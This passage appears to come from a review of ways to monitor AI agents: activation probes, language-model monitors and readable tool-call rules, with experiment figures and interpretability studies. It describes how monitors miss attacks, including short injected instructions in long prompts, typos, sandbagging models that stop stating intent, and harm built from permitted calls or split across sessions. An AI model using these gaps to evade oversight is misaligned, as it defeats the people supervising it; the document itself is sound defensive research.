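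| Monitor | False positives, long coding prompts | False positives, multi-turn security talk | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, multi-turn | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
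| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 4.9% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe with short windows (selected) | 1.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

On short prompts, the mean linear probe is moderately worse than the best monitors. It misses 13.7% of attacks, while the selected attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each miss 8.6%. The gap becomes large on longer inputs.

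The weighted error in the last column understates those losses. It counts a false positive on ordinary traffic far more than a missed attack, because ordinary traffic is much more common. Kramár and colleagues state weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions, but their published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. At that weight, missing 99% of the long attacks adds only about 1.7 points to the linear probe's error. With the stated weight of 5, the totals would be about 12.3% for the mean linear probe, 4.2% for the selected attention probe and 3.1% for Flash.

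The totals also include two sets of deliberately disguised attacks. Without them, and with the weights that fit the published figures, the errors are about 4.3%, 1.9% and 1.6%, in the same order. Under ordinary shifts, the attention probe is close to Flash and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, though the error bars are too wide to be sure which is more accurate. It is much more certain that the linear probe is worse than the attention probe, because the selected attention probe beat the mean linear probe every time the researchers resampled their training runs.

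### Why averaging hides a short attack

Suppose a prompt has n tokens, of which k belong to an attack. If the attack tokens score h on average and the others score b, the mean score is

b + (k/n)(h − b).

An attack raises the mean score in proportion to its share of the prompt. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a 1,000-token attack, and the attack tokens score 6 and the rest −1, as in the earlier email example, the mean is −0.992, compared with −1 for a harmless prompt. Even a small difference in how the surrounding code scores can exceed that 0.008 increase. The attack tokens would have to score 899 each for the mean to reach zero.

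An AI office assistant might open a hundred files during a task and then write one sentence that sends the payroll to a stranger. That sentence will barely change the score of a monitor that averages over the whole session.

A moving average avoids the problem because it depends mostly on the last few tokens. The version in both studies is

Eₜ = ½sₜ + ½Eₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the score of token t, and the probe's final score is the highest value that E reaches. If E starts at −1 and five tokens in a row score 6, E rises through 2.5, 4.25, 5.13 and 5.56 to 5.78. It reaches the same value in a prompt of 200 tokens or 900,000. With this rule, the linear probe on Gemini missed only 1.7% of the long attacks.

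The change also caused many more false positives. Their rate rose from 0.5% to 13.6% on long harmless coding prompts and from 8.2% to 75.4% on harmless conversations about security. (The published rates for those conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably has 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged 46 after the change.) The overall error rose from 6.18% to 8.63%, so the monitor got worse by the team's own measure.

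Some rise is inevitable with any rule that takes a maximum, because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score high. If each token has an independent chance q of pushing the score over the threshold, the chance of a false alarm on a prompt of n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in ten million, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of raising an alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a chance of about 8.6%. Training made this worse because Kramár and colleagues fitted the weights to the mean and applied the moving average only afterwards, so training did not penalise occasional high-scoring tokens in harmless text.

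The selected attention probe balances missed attacks and false alarms better than the linear probe. It passes each token's activations through hidden layers, computes weighted averages within ten-token windows, and takes the highest average. It misses 3.0% of long attacks and flags 1.2% of long harmless prompts. At a similar miss rate, the linear probe flags about eleven times as many long harmless prompts.

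Nonlinearity alone doesn't solve the problem. The standard attention probe also has hidden layers, but it missed 87.9% of the long attacks because its learned weights still spread over the whole prompt. Training it on long prompts as well cut the miss rate to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much. The failure on long prompts therefore comes from both how the probe combines tokens and what data it was trained on. The comparison doesn't include a linear probe trained on long prompts, so we can't tell from these results how much of the remaining gap such training would close.

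### Typing errors and numerical noise

The choice of token can matter just as much for short inputs. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied a linear probe that detects malicious prompts from only the last token of the user's message. They added about three ordinary typos to each message, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop instead of a question mark, mostly near the end. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so it again missed most of the drop in detection.

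A typo rotates the activation vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, more than the typical angle between the activations of two unrelated prompts in the same model. The effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The probe used activations from the position where the disturbance was greatest.

To test whether a more flexible classifier would do better, David and colleagues applied a small neural network at the same token. It lost 12.5 percentage points of detection, about the same as the linear probe's 12.0. A linear probe that averages over the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points, so the first probe's loss came from its position rather than its linearity.

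Typos throughout the message are harder to handle. When the researchers corrupted every second word, the 16-token linear probe lost 4.5 points, an attention probe lost 3.8, and a network with hidden layers that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8. This test has more typos than people normally make, and it sometimes changed how the language model itself responded.

The best remedy kept the probe linear but changed where it was applied. The team added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, used the activations at the end of that text, and removed it before the model replied. A probe trained this way detected 98.7% of malicious prompts with the original three slips and 99.3% without them. Anthropic's extra sentence helps for a related reason, since it also moves the probe to a place where the activations are more stable. All the detection figures come from one model,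 Llama-3.1-8B. They don't show whether a language model that reads the text would be a steadier monitor, because none was tested.

Activations also change slightly for reasons unrelated to the text. Computers round off long sums, so the result can depend on the order of addition, and a graphics processor may change that order depending on how many requests it handles at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 linear and nonlinear probes and tested them with different batch sizes and numerical formats. On prompts, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts flipped.

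Verdicts were less stable for text that the model generated itself. By the twentieth token, 2.8% differed between two runs. When the model had produced the same tokens at every point checked, only about 0.15% differed, compared with 12.9% when the text had changed. Rounding occasionally led the model to choose a different word, so the probe then judged a different text. The two tasks, film reviews and spam messages, are fairly easy, and verdicts may flip more often on tasks with more borderline cases. A company that wants its staff to be able to reproduce an alarm should save the generated text along with the score.

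### Datasets the probe has never seen

Most probe studies train and test on different examples from the same sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows that this can overstate how well a probe works on new sources. He combined 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples, and trained a linear probe on the last token of each prompt. With the usual split, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. When he trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, the AUROC over all such tests was 0.912. Across four models from three families, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

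One likely reason is that a probe can learn where an example came from. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognizes one of them can predict the label. Fomin found that a linear classifier could identify the source dataset from the activations 89% of the time. A company would create the same problem if it took its harmful emails from a staged exercise and its harmless ones from real mail, since the probe could learn the style of the exercise. Single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation, though, because the loss was also large on datasets that contained both classes.

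Results vary so much between datasets that the average is a poor guide. The probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in one dataset and 43% in another. In a collection of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, probing detected 98.9% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with activations from a small Qwen model.

Linearity accounts for little of the detection that linear probes give up. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network lowered AUROC on unseen datasets from 0.912 to 0.841 and slightly lowered average accuracy. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. In a similar test by David and colleagues, accuracy on unseen datasets was 77.5% for the last-token linear probe and 82.1% for the best nonlinear one, but the linear probe with the added text reached 81.5%.

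(Fomin's results also complicate the case against sparse autoencoders. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on SAE features did worse on unseen datasets than the ordinary probe, as earlier studies would suggest. On Gemma-3-27B it did better, with an average accuracy of 76.2% against 68.3%.)

Probes improve substantially when their training data includes examples from the setting where they will be used. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues found that adding 32 such labelled examples raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it exceeded 0.97, higher than any of the prompted language models. They didn't give the neural monitors they had trained the same extra examples, so it isn't clear which would have gained more. But retraining a probe takes little compute, and a company's reviewers could label 256 emails in a few days, although finding enough harmful ones would be harder.

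### When the text no longer gives the behaviour away

People monitor activations mainly in the hope that they reveal things the agent doesn't write down. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports results that weaken this hope. The paper tests probes for three behaviours: deliberately doing badly on a task (sandbagging), telling users what they want to hear, and bias. In such tests, the text often reveals the behaviour. For example, the instructions might tell the model to underperform, or the model might mention in its reasoning that it is doing so.

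When the researchers removed the tokens that gave the behaviour away, the AUROC fell by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On those models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests and 0.5 for random guessing.

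These probes detected words about the behaviour more than the behaviour itself. A language model reading the transcript could have found the same words, and sometimes so could a keyword rule. It's unclear from the results whether the training examples taught the probes to rely on such words, or whether the activations contained no other signal that a linear probe could use. In the second case, a nonlinear probe might do better. Either way, a company can't assume that a probe will keep working when an agent stops writing down its intentions. It should test the probe on examples with the telltale text removed, as researchers already do with monitors that read outputs.

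### Mistakes that neural monitors share

A language model that reads the whole text can miss the same attacks. In the Gemini tests, Flash Lite missed 55.4% of attacks in long prompts. Flash missed 6.1%, but it raised false alarms on 19.7% of the harmless security conversations, more than twice the mean linear probe's rate.

Fomin compared his linear probe with two neural monitors on datasets that the probe had not seen. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, and the other monitor was Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt asking it to judge. The probe's figures use a strict threshold, which gives it about the same false positive rate as Llama Guard:

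| Monitor | Harmful requests detected | Instructions hidden in outside text detected | Malicious tool use detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 64.7% | 53.1% | 91.5% | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 27.4% | cannot process it | 3.0% |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard is far better than the linear probe at detecting plain harmful requests, which Meta trained it to do. The probe is better at finding instructions hidden in emails and documents, which are the greater danger for an office assistant. The prompted model's low score depends partly on the wording of its prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, it detected between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and the version with the highest detection rate flagged 18.9% of harmless cases. The best version that a company could reasonably use detected 46%, compared with 68%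 for the probe at the same false positive rate. A larger prompted model might well outperform the probe, but these results show that neural monitors are not always better than linear probes.

In the newest comparison, a probe outperformed a much larger language model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They split recordings of agents at work into short chunks, had a language model label each one, and used more than a million labelled chunks to develop the probe. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless recordings in validation, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. The language model Kimi K3, used as a text monitor, detected 72.7%. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labels produced by the same procedure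 as the test labels.

This probe is nonlinear. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters and a memory that it updates at every token, so it can judge a command in light of an earlier request. Alfano and colleagues note that removing the hidden layer, input normalisation and memory would reduce the design to a linear probe. Those components let it use context in ways a weighted sum can't, but they also make its rule impossible for a person to read.

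## Can readable rules over an agent's actions catch bad runs?

An agent affects the outside world through its tool calls. A company can log each call's tool name, arguments, result and any error message, even if it can't see inside the model. Some researchers learn rules from past runs to predict which runs will fail. Others write rules by hand to forbid particular actions.

### From a log to yes/no conditions

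Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, present LeBet, a system that watches a coding agent and stops runs that look likely to fail. It first turns the log into yes/no conditions, which it checks again after every step. Two of the simplest ask whether the current call failed and whether the agent has made the same call before. On an invented log, they work like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result | Failed? | Repeated? |
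|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace "total=0" in a file | Text not found | Yes | No |
| 2 | Read the file | Success | No | No |
| 3 | Replace "total=0" in the file | Text not found | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Replace "total= 0" in the file | Text not found | Yes | No |

The fourth call is much the same mistake with an extra space, but LeBet counts a call as repeated only if the tool and its input are identical. Any rule built on these two conditions must treat step 4 like a first failure.

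Chen and colleagues had a language model propose conditions, then varied their thresholds and time windows to get 2,678 conditions, or 5,356 counting their negations. Most concern errors, repeated calls, edits and failed tests. A few search the agent's written reasoning for words such as "stuck" or "confused", so they would fail if the agent stopped writing its reasoning down.

### Learning the rule set

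LeBet learns an OR-of-AND rule set. Each rule is a group of conditions that must all hold, and the monitor *fires* at a step if any rule applies. A single firing is weak evidence that a run will fail, because successful runs also contain errors. LeBet therefore tracks the share of steps so far at which the monitor has fired, and searches for rules that keep this share low throughout successful runs and high throughout failing ones.

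LeBet looks for rules that keep the share low in successful runs and high in failing ones. For each successful training run, it takes the highest share from step 50 onwards, and for each failing run, the lowest. It may ignore the worst tenth of the successes and the worst three fifths of the failures, and it maximises the gap between the highest figure among the remaining successes and the lowest among the remaining failures. With the best rules it found, the share from step 50 onwards never rose above 68% in 31 of the 34 successful runs and never fell below 88% in 59 of the 146 failing ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. LeBet searches by adding or removing one rule or condition at a time, so unlike the solvers for optimal trees and lists, it can't prove that its rules are the best available.

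The selected monitor fires if any of these seven rules applies:

1. At least eight repeated calls failed in the last 50 steps.
2. The agent's text showed signs of difficulty at eight steps in a row, ending eight steps ago.
3. At least two repeated calls failed in the last five steps.
4. At least three calls failed in the five steps ending eight steps ago, or the run is too short to have such a window.
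5. The agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps ago.
6. The agent repeated at most one call in its first 50 steps, and fewer than 32 repeated calls had failed as of two steps ago.
7. At least two calls failed in the first 20 steps, but at most two tests failed in the last 16 steps and at most seven in the first 50.

Rule 6 is strange because it marks an agent down for hardly repeating itself. How much this matters depends on how LeBet adds up the rule firings.

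### The running bet

LeBet treats the firings as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 and bets at each step that the monitor will fire. After t steps the gambler has

Eₜ = the product, over steps s = 1 to t, of e^(λXₛ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ),

where Xₛ is 1 if the monitor fired at step s and 0 if not, p₀ is a reference rate of firing, and λ sets the size of the bets. LeBet stops the run when Eₜ reaches 1/α, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.

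Let p₀ = 0.2, e^λ = 4 and α = 0.05. The denominator is 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so each firing multiplies the gambler's money by 4/1.6 = 2.5 and each silence multiplies it by 1/1.6 = 0.625. The threshold is 1/α = 20. Four firings in a row take the money to 2.5, 6.25, 15.6 and 39.1, so it passes the threshold at the fourth step. If a silence follows the second firing, the sequence is 2.5, 6.25, 3.9, 9.8 and 24.4, and the money passes the threshold at the fifth step.

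The threshold is 1/α because the bet is fair for runs in which the monitor fires at the reference rate. If the monitor has a 20% chance of firing at every step, whatever happened before, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the gambler's money stays at 1 on average. If more than 5% of such runs reached 20, a gambler who stopped there would average more than 1, which is impossible with a fair bet. So at most 5% of these runs ever reach the threshold, however long they last. A probe that takes the highest score in a prompt doesn't have this guarantee.

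In the actual test, p₀ was 0.78, halfway between 68% and 88%, and α was 0.01. Each firing multiplied the evidence by about 1.065 and each silence multiplied it by 0.768, so one silence cancelled about four firings. With no silences, it took 73 firings for the evidence to pass the threshold of 100.

Rule 6 therefore acts as a time limit. If an agent repeats at most one call in its first 50 steps, the monitor fires at every step and stops the run at step 73 if it is still going. LeBet stopped one successful run at step 73, when the agent had corrected a default file permission and was searching the documentation, with rules 6 and 7 both active. It stopped a failing run at the same step with exactly the same evidence, though that agent was repeating an edit that kept failing. Different rules had fired in the two runs, but the bet records only whether any rule fired.

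### What the error guarantee assumes

The fair-bet argument assumes a known firing rate, but LeBet learns its rules and its reference rate from the same data. Chen and colleagues account for this by adding a learning error to α. If the learning error is 2% and the rules fire on successful runs no more often than the reference rate, LeBet stops at most 3% of successful runs when α is 1%, and at most 7% when α is 5%. The proof checker Lean has verified their proofs.

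The guarantee has two main assumptions. The first is that future successful runs are statistically interchangeable with the logged successful runs, and future failing runs with the logged failing runs. A new model or a new kind of task can break this assumption. The second is that the learning is stable, meaning that swapping some training runs for others rarely changes how often the monitor fires on a given run.

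A small log weakens the guarantee even when both assumptions hold. With 34 successful runs and perfectly stable learning, the paper's simplified formula gives a learning error of at least about 36% at 95% confidence. Setting α to 1% therefore doesn't guarantee that LeBet will stop only 1% of good runs.

### How well it stopped failing runs

Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on 120 further tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, with Ministral 3 8B as the agent. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and saved 34.46% of all tokens. It also stopped 3 of the 22 runs that would have solved their task, a false positive rate of 13.64%, so the agent fixed 19 bugs instead of 22. Of the runs that LeBet let finish, 21.59% solved their task, compared with 18.33% of all runs without the monitor.

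Because most runs failed anyway, the monitor looks better at spotting failures than it was. Stopping 32 of the 120 runs at random would catch about 26 failures on average, and LeBet caught 29. A random choice would do at least as well about one time in ten. LeBet saved many tokens, but a simple limit on the number of steps might achieve much of the same saving, and the test compared LeBet only with letting every run continue.

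LeBet also detects failing runs, not malicious ones. An agent could email the payroll file to a stranger and finish in five steps without making an error or repeating anything, and LeBet can't stop any run before step 50. A company could use the same method to learn rules for malicious runs if it had a log with enough of them.

### Writing the rules by hand

Companies have few logged examples of serious harm, but they often know which actions they won't tolerate. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules about such actions. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. One rule has the agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider.

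In Wang and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code. It also eliminated hazardous actions by an agent controlling a robot arm in all ten categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results don't show how well such rules handle unforeseen hazards.

An AgentSpec rule reads like a sentence, but each condition in it is a small program. For example, the rule "Stop pouring unless the target can safely get wet" depends on a list of objects that someone has to write. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, one of them blocked all pouring, even watering a plant. Another did not block putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

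*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that state what an agent may do. A rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is the finance director. Progent applies any prohibitions first, then blocks the call unless a rule allows it. It therefore blocks actions that nobody thought of, which a list of prohibitions alone would let through.

A language model writes a new Progent policy for each task and updates it as the agent gets more information. Before an update takes effect, a solver checks whether it would allow any call that the old policy blocked. If it would, the update needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of updates did. An instruction hidden in an email may mislead the language model, but it can't give the agent new permissions unless a person or an automatic setting approves them.

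*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) has a language model translate a company's written policy into rules, which a separate program then checks for errors. The checks proved necessary because some translated rules were unworkable. For example, "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools needed for authentication. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for an airline survived the checks. In a simulated airline service, those 10 rules cut the share of bookings, payments and other changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. For a retailer, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

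*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived permit for each call. Its rules can also check where an argument came from. For example, it blocks a payment if the account number appears only in a document the agent read, and not in the user's request or another trusted source.

All three systems for controlling tool calls were tried on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, chat and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads:

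| Rules and testers | Tasks and agent | Successful attacks, without and with the rules | Harmless tasks lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | All, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 3.1 |
| Progent, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | All, GPT-4o | 45.6% → about 5% | about 13 |
| Progent, Yu and colleagues | Banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 16.7 |
| NOMOS, Yu and colleagues | Banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0.0% | 8.3 |
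| AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | All, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 |
| AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | All, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 7.2 |

Short rules clearly stop most of these attacks, but it is less certain how many harmless tasks they cause agents to fail. Agents using Progent failed far more harmless tasks when its competitors tested it, and as Rudin noted of published comparisons, researchers have little reason to tune a rival method well. The banking comparison also has only 16 tasks, too few to establish that agents fail fewer harmless tasks with NOMOS than with Progent.

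One banking task shows why it is hard to block attacks without also blocking legitimate tasks. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the correct account number appears only in that file. An attacker can put a different number there. Progent's policy was based on the user's request, which named no account, so it let some payments to the attacker through. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, so it blocked both the payment to the attacker and the genuine one.

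Rules can also help an agent complete its tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple checks that stop an agent before it makes a mistaken, irreversible change to a database. According to Yu and colleagues, four of these checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. But strict rules can hinder a weak agent. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with a small language model and a shield, which checks each proposed action against a formal rule. The shield refused 4.6 calls per harmless run and 2.4 per attacked run.

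### Rules that choose among neural skills

Readable rules can also decide what an agent does next, leaving a neural network to do it. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, tested this in video games with a system called NEXUS. In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. A short program chooses among three neural skills:

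1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

NEXUS uses four rules and three checks per decision, while an earlier system that used rules to choose individual joystick moves needed 16 rules and about 24 checks. NEXUS matched or beat ordinary neural players in most comparisons and rescued more divers. When the researchers removed all the enemies from *Seaquest*, NEXUS's score rose, while the ordinary players' scores fell or stayed low.

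A reader can see from the rules that the submarine will surface when oxygen is low, even if an enemy is directly above it. But the rules don't show how it will steer on the way up, because a neural network controls the steering. An office assistant could have a similar program that chooses the "pay a bill" skill only when the user asks for a payment. The program would show why the agent had started a payment, but someone would still have to check the amount and the account. The game rules also relied on exact positions for every object, and Emunds and colleagues have not yet tested how well people understand the rules.

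### Harm made of permitted steps

Suppose an office assistant is allowed to read the payroll, edit the customer newsletter and send it out. If the assistant copies salaries into the newsletter and sends it, the rules allow every call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites STAC, a collection of attacks that each combine several harmless-looking calls and succeed more than 90% of the time. The paper proposes checking the whole sequence of calls instead of each call separately.

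A readable rule can catch a bad run if its author anticipates the sequence of actions. For example, it could forbid all outside email once the agent has opened a restricted file. AgentCap has similar rules, which stop an agent from holding two dangerous permissions in the same session. Under such a rule, an assistant that has checked a salary can't send the newsletter until a new session starts. The rule also fails if the agent saves the salaries in a draft and sends it in a new session the next day. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave cross-session tracking of information for future work.

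An attack sometimes needs only a single call that the rules permit. In 8 of 288 banking attacks on NOMOS, the agent diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. Progent has the same limit. If a user asks the agent to buy a printer, an attacker may persuade it to choose the attacker's printer from several acceptable ones. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule applied consistently may still be wrong or incomplete.

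### Harm that lies in meaning

Suppose an agent emails the finance director a summary that reports a loss as a profit. A rule that checks the recipient, attachments and sending time would not stop the email, because the recipient is correct, there is no attachment and the agent sent it during office hours. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap also aimed to change what the agent told the user, without any forbidden tool call.

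A program could check a single figure, such as profit, by comparing the email with the ledger. But a summary can give every figure correctly and still mislead, for example by presenting a one-off sale as steady growth. A person or a language model has to read the summary to catch that.

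## Does reading a monitor help people find its errors?

People might read a short monitor to audit it before the company switches it on, looking for kinds of email that it would misjudge. They might also read it later, when it raises an alarm, to help them decide whether that email is harmful. An audit is much more likely to reveal a systematic gap in the rule, because a reviewer who sees only alarms never sees the emails that the monitor let through. The best argument for readable monitors is about audits, but the largest experiments on readable models asked people to judge single cases.

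### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another model in the project was a set of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

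The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent those patients home. Testing the model on held-back patients could not have revealed the problem, because they had received the same treatment, and a model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better.

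The team rejected the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same asthma pattern. They knew ways to repair that fault but worried about others nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on 4,352 others. The model had a chart for each of 46 features and for ten pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846. One chart showed asthma lowering the risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw that chart. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because they too led to earlier or more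 intensive care. The heart-rate chart looked odd because the data had no values between 40 and 120. Normal heart rates were apparently all coded as zero.

The original discovery of the asthma rule is better evidence than the later model, because the researchers already knew about the problem by 2015. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account on the website of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team found the rule surprising and asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors worked out the likely cause. The readers caught the error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they might have missed a false rule that sounded plausible. Nobody knows how many other bad patterns they overlooked, so we can't infer from this case how often an audit succeeds.

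### The same mistake in a monitor

A company could easily make the asthma mistake with its email monitor. Suppose a manager has always checked messages to more than 50 people before they go out. The log will contain hardly any harmful mass emails, so a monitor trained on it will give messages with many recipients a lower risk score. In a points table, the reader would see a line that subtracts two points for more than 50 recipients. If the company dropped the manager's check because it had the monitor, it would lose its protection against mass leaks, but the monitor's results on the old log would still look excellent.

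Reading a monitor can also expose a shortcut it learned from the data. If most of the harmful emails in the log come from an exercise that the security team staged on a Sunday, the best small tree may start by asking whether it is Sunday, and anyone who reads the tree will object to that question. A linear probe could learn the same shortcut, but its weights would have no labels to reveal it. LeBet's rule against agents that hardly repeat themselves is a real example of a suspicious line, since it is in effect a time limit.

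After the company fixes the bad line, someone has to read the new version of the monitor too. If the company removes the column for recipients and retrains the monitor, the new version may learn the same pattern from a related column, such as whether the email went to a mailing list.

These errors are easy to spot when each is in a single line, but in a longer model they can arise from several lines together. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined three methods that add up the effects of many rules. The individual rules were readable, but some fired together with opposite effects, and others used the same feature at several thresholds. Suppose one rule adds a point above five recipients, another adds a point above 20, and a third subtracts three points above 50 if there is no attachment. A message to 60 people with no attachment then scores −1, although two of the three rules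 count a long recipient list as a warning sign. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found flaws such as overlapping rules in models from well-known toolkits. It also notes that a path through a decision tree can include questions that are unnecessary for reaching its verdict.

### What happened when people saw the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 members of the public, on how readability affects people's decisions. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the formula. The two-feature formula included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000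 for each square foot.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the prediction, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version as a black box. On average, people would have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them.

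To see whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the wrong price. The table converts the published test statistics into standard deviations:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | How much closer people stayed to the wrong price if they saw the formula |
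|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before they saw the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Two odd apartments, and no guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | 0.00 and 0.16 (neither significant) |

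These effects are modest. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.35 means that if we pick one person who saw the formula and one who didn't at random, the one who saw it will stay closer to the wrong price about 60% of the time. Results for a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, were mixed. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula priced it less accurately, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far the two groups departed from the model.

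Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. People who could predict the model's answer had just written down a price that was too high, which may also have influenced their own estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction. A later analysis of the first two experiments supports the distraction explanation. Among the groups with a model, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

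A company could apply this when reviewing alarms by having staff judge an email before they see the monitor's rule, and by warning them when an email is unlike those in the log. But the evidence for this is indirect, because the participants were laypeople estimating prices, and a tree with three leaves has far less in it to distract a trained reviewer. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ for experts, classification tasks or rule lists.

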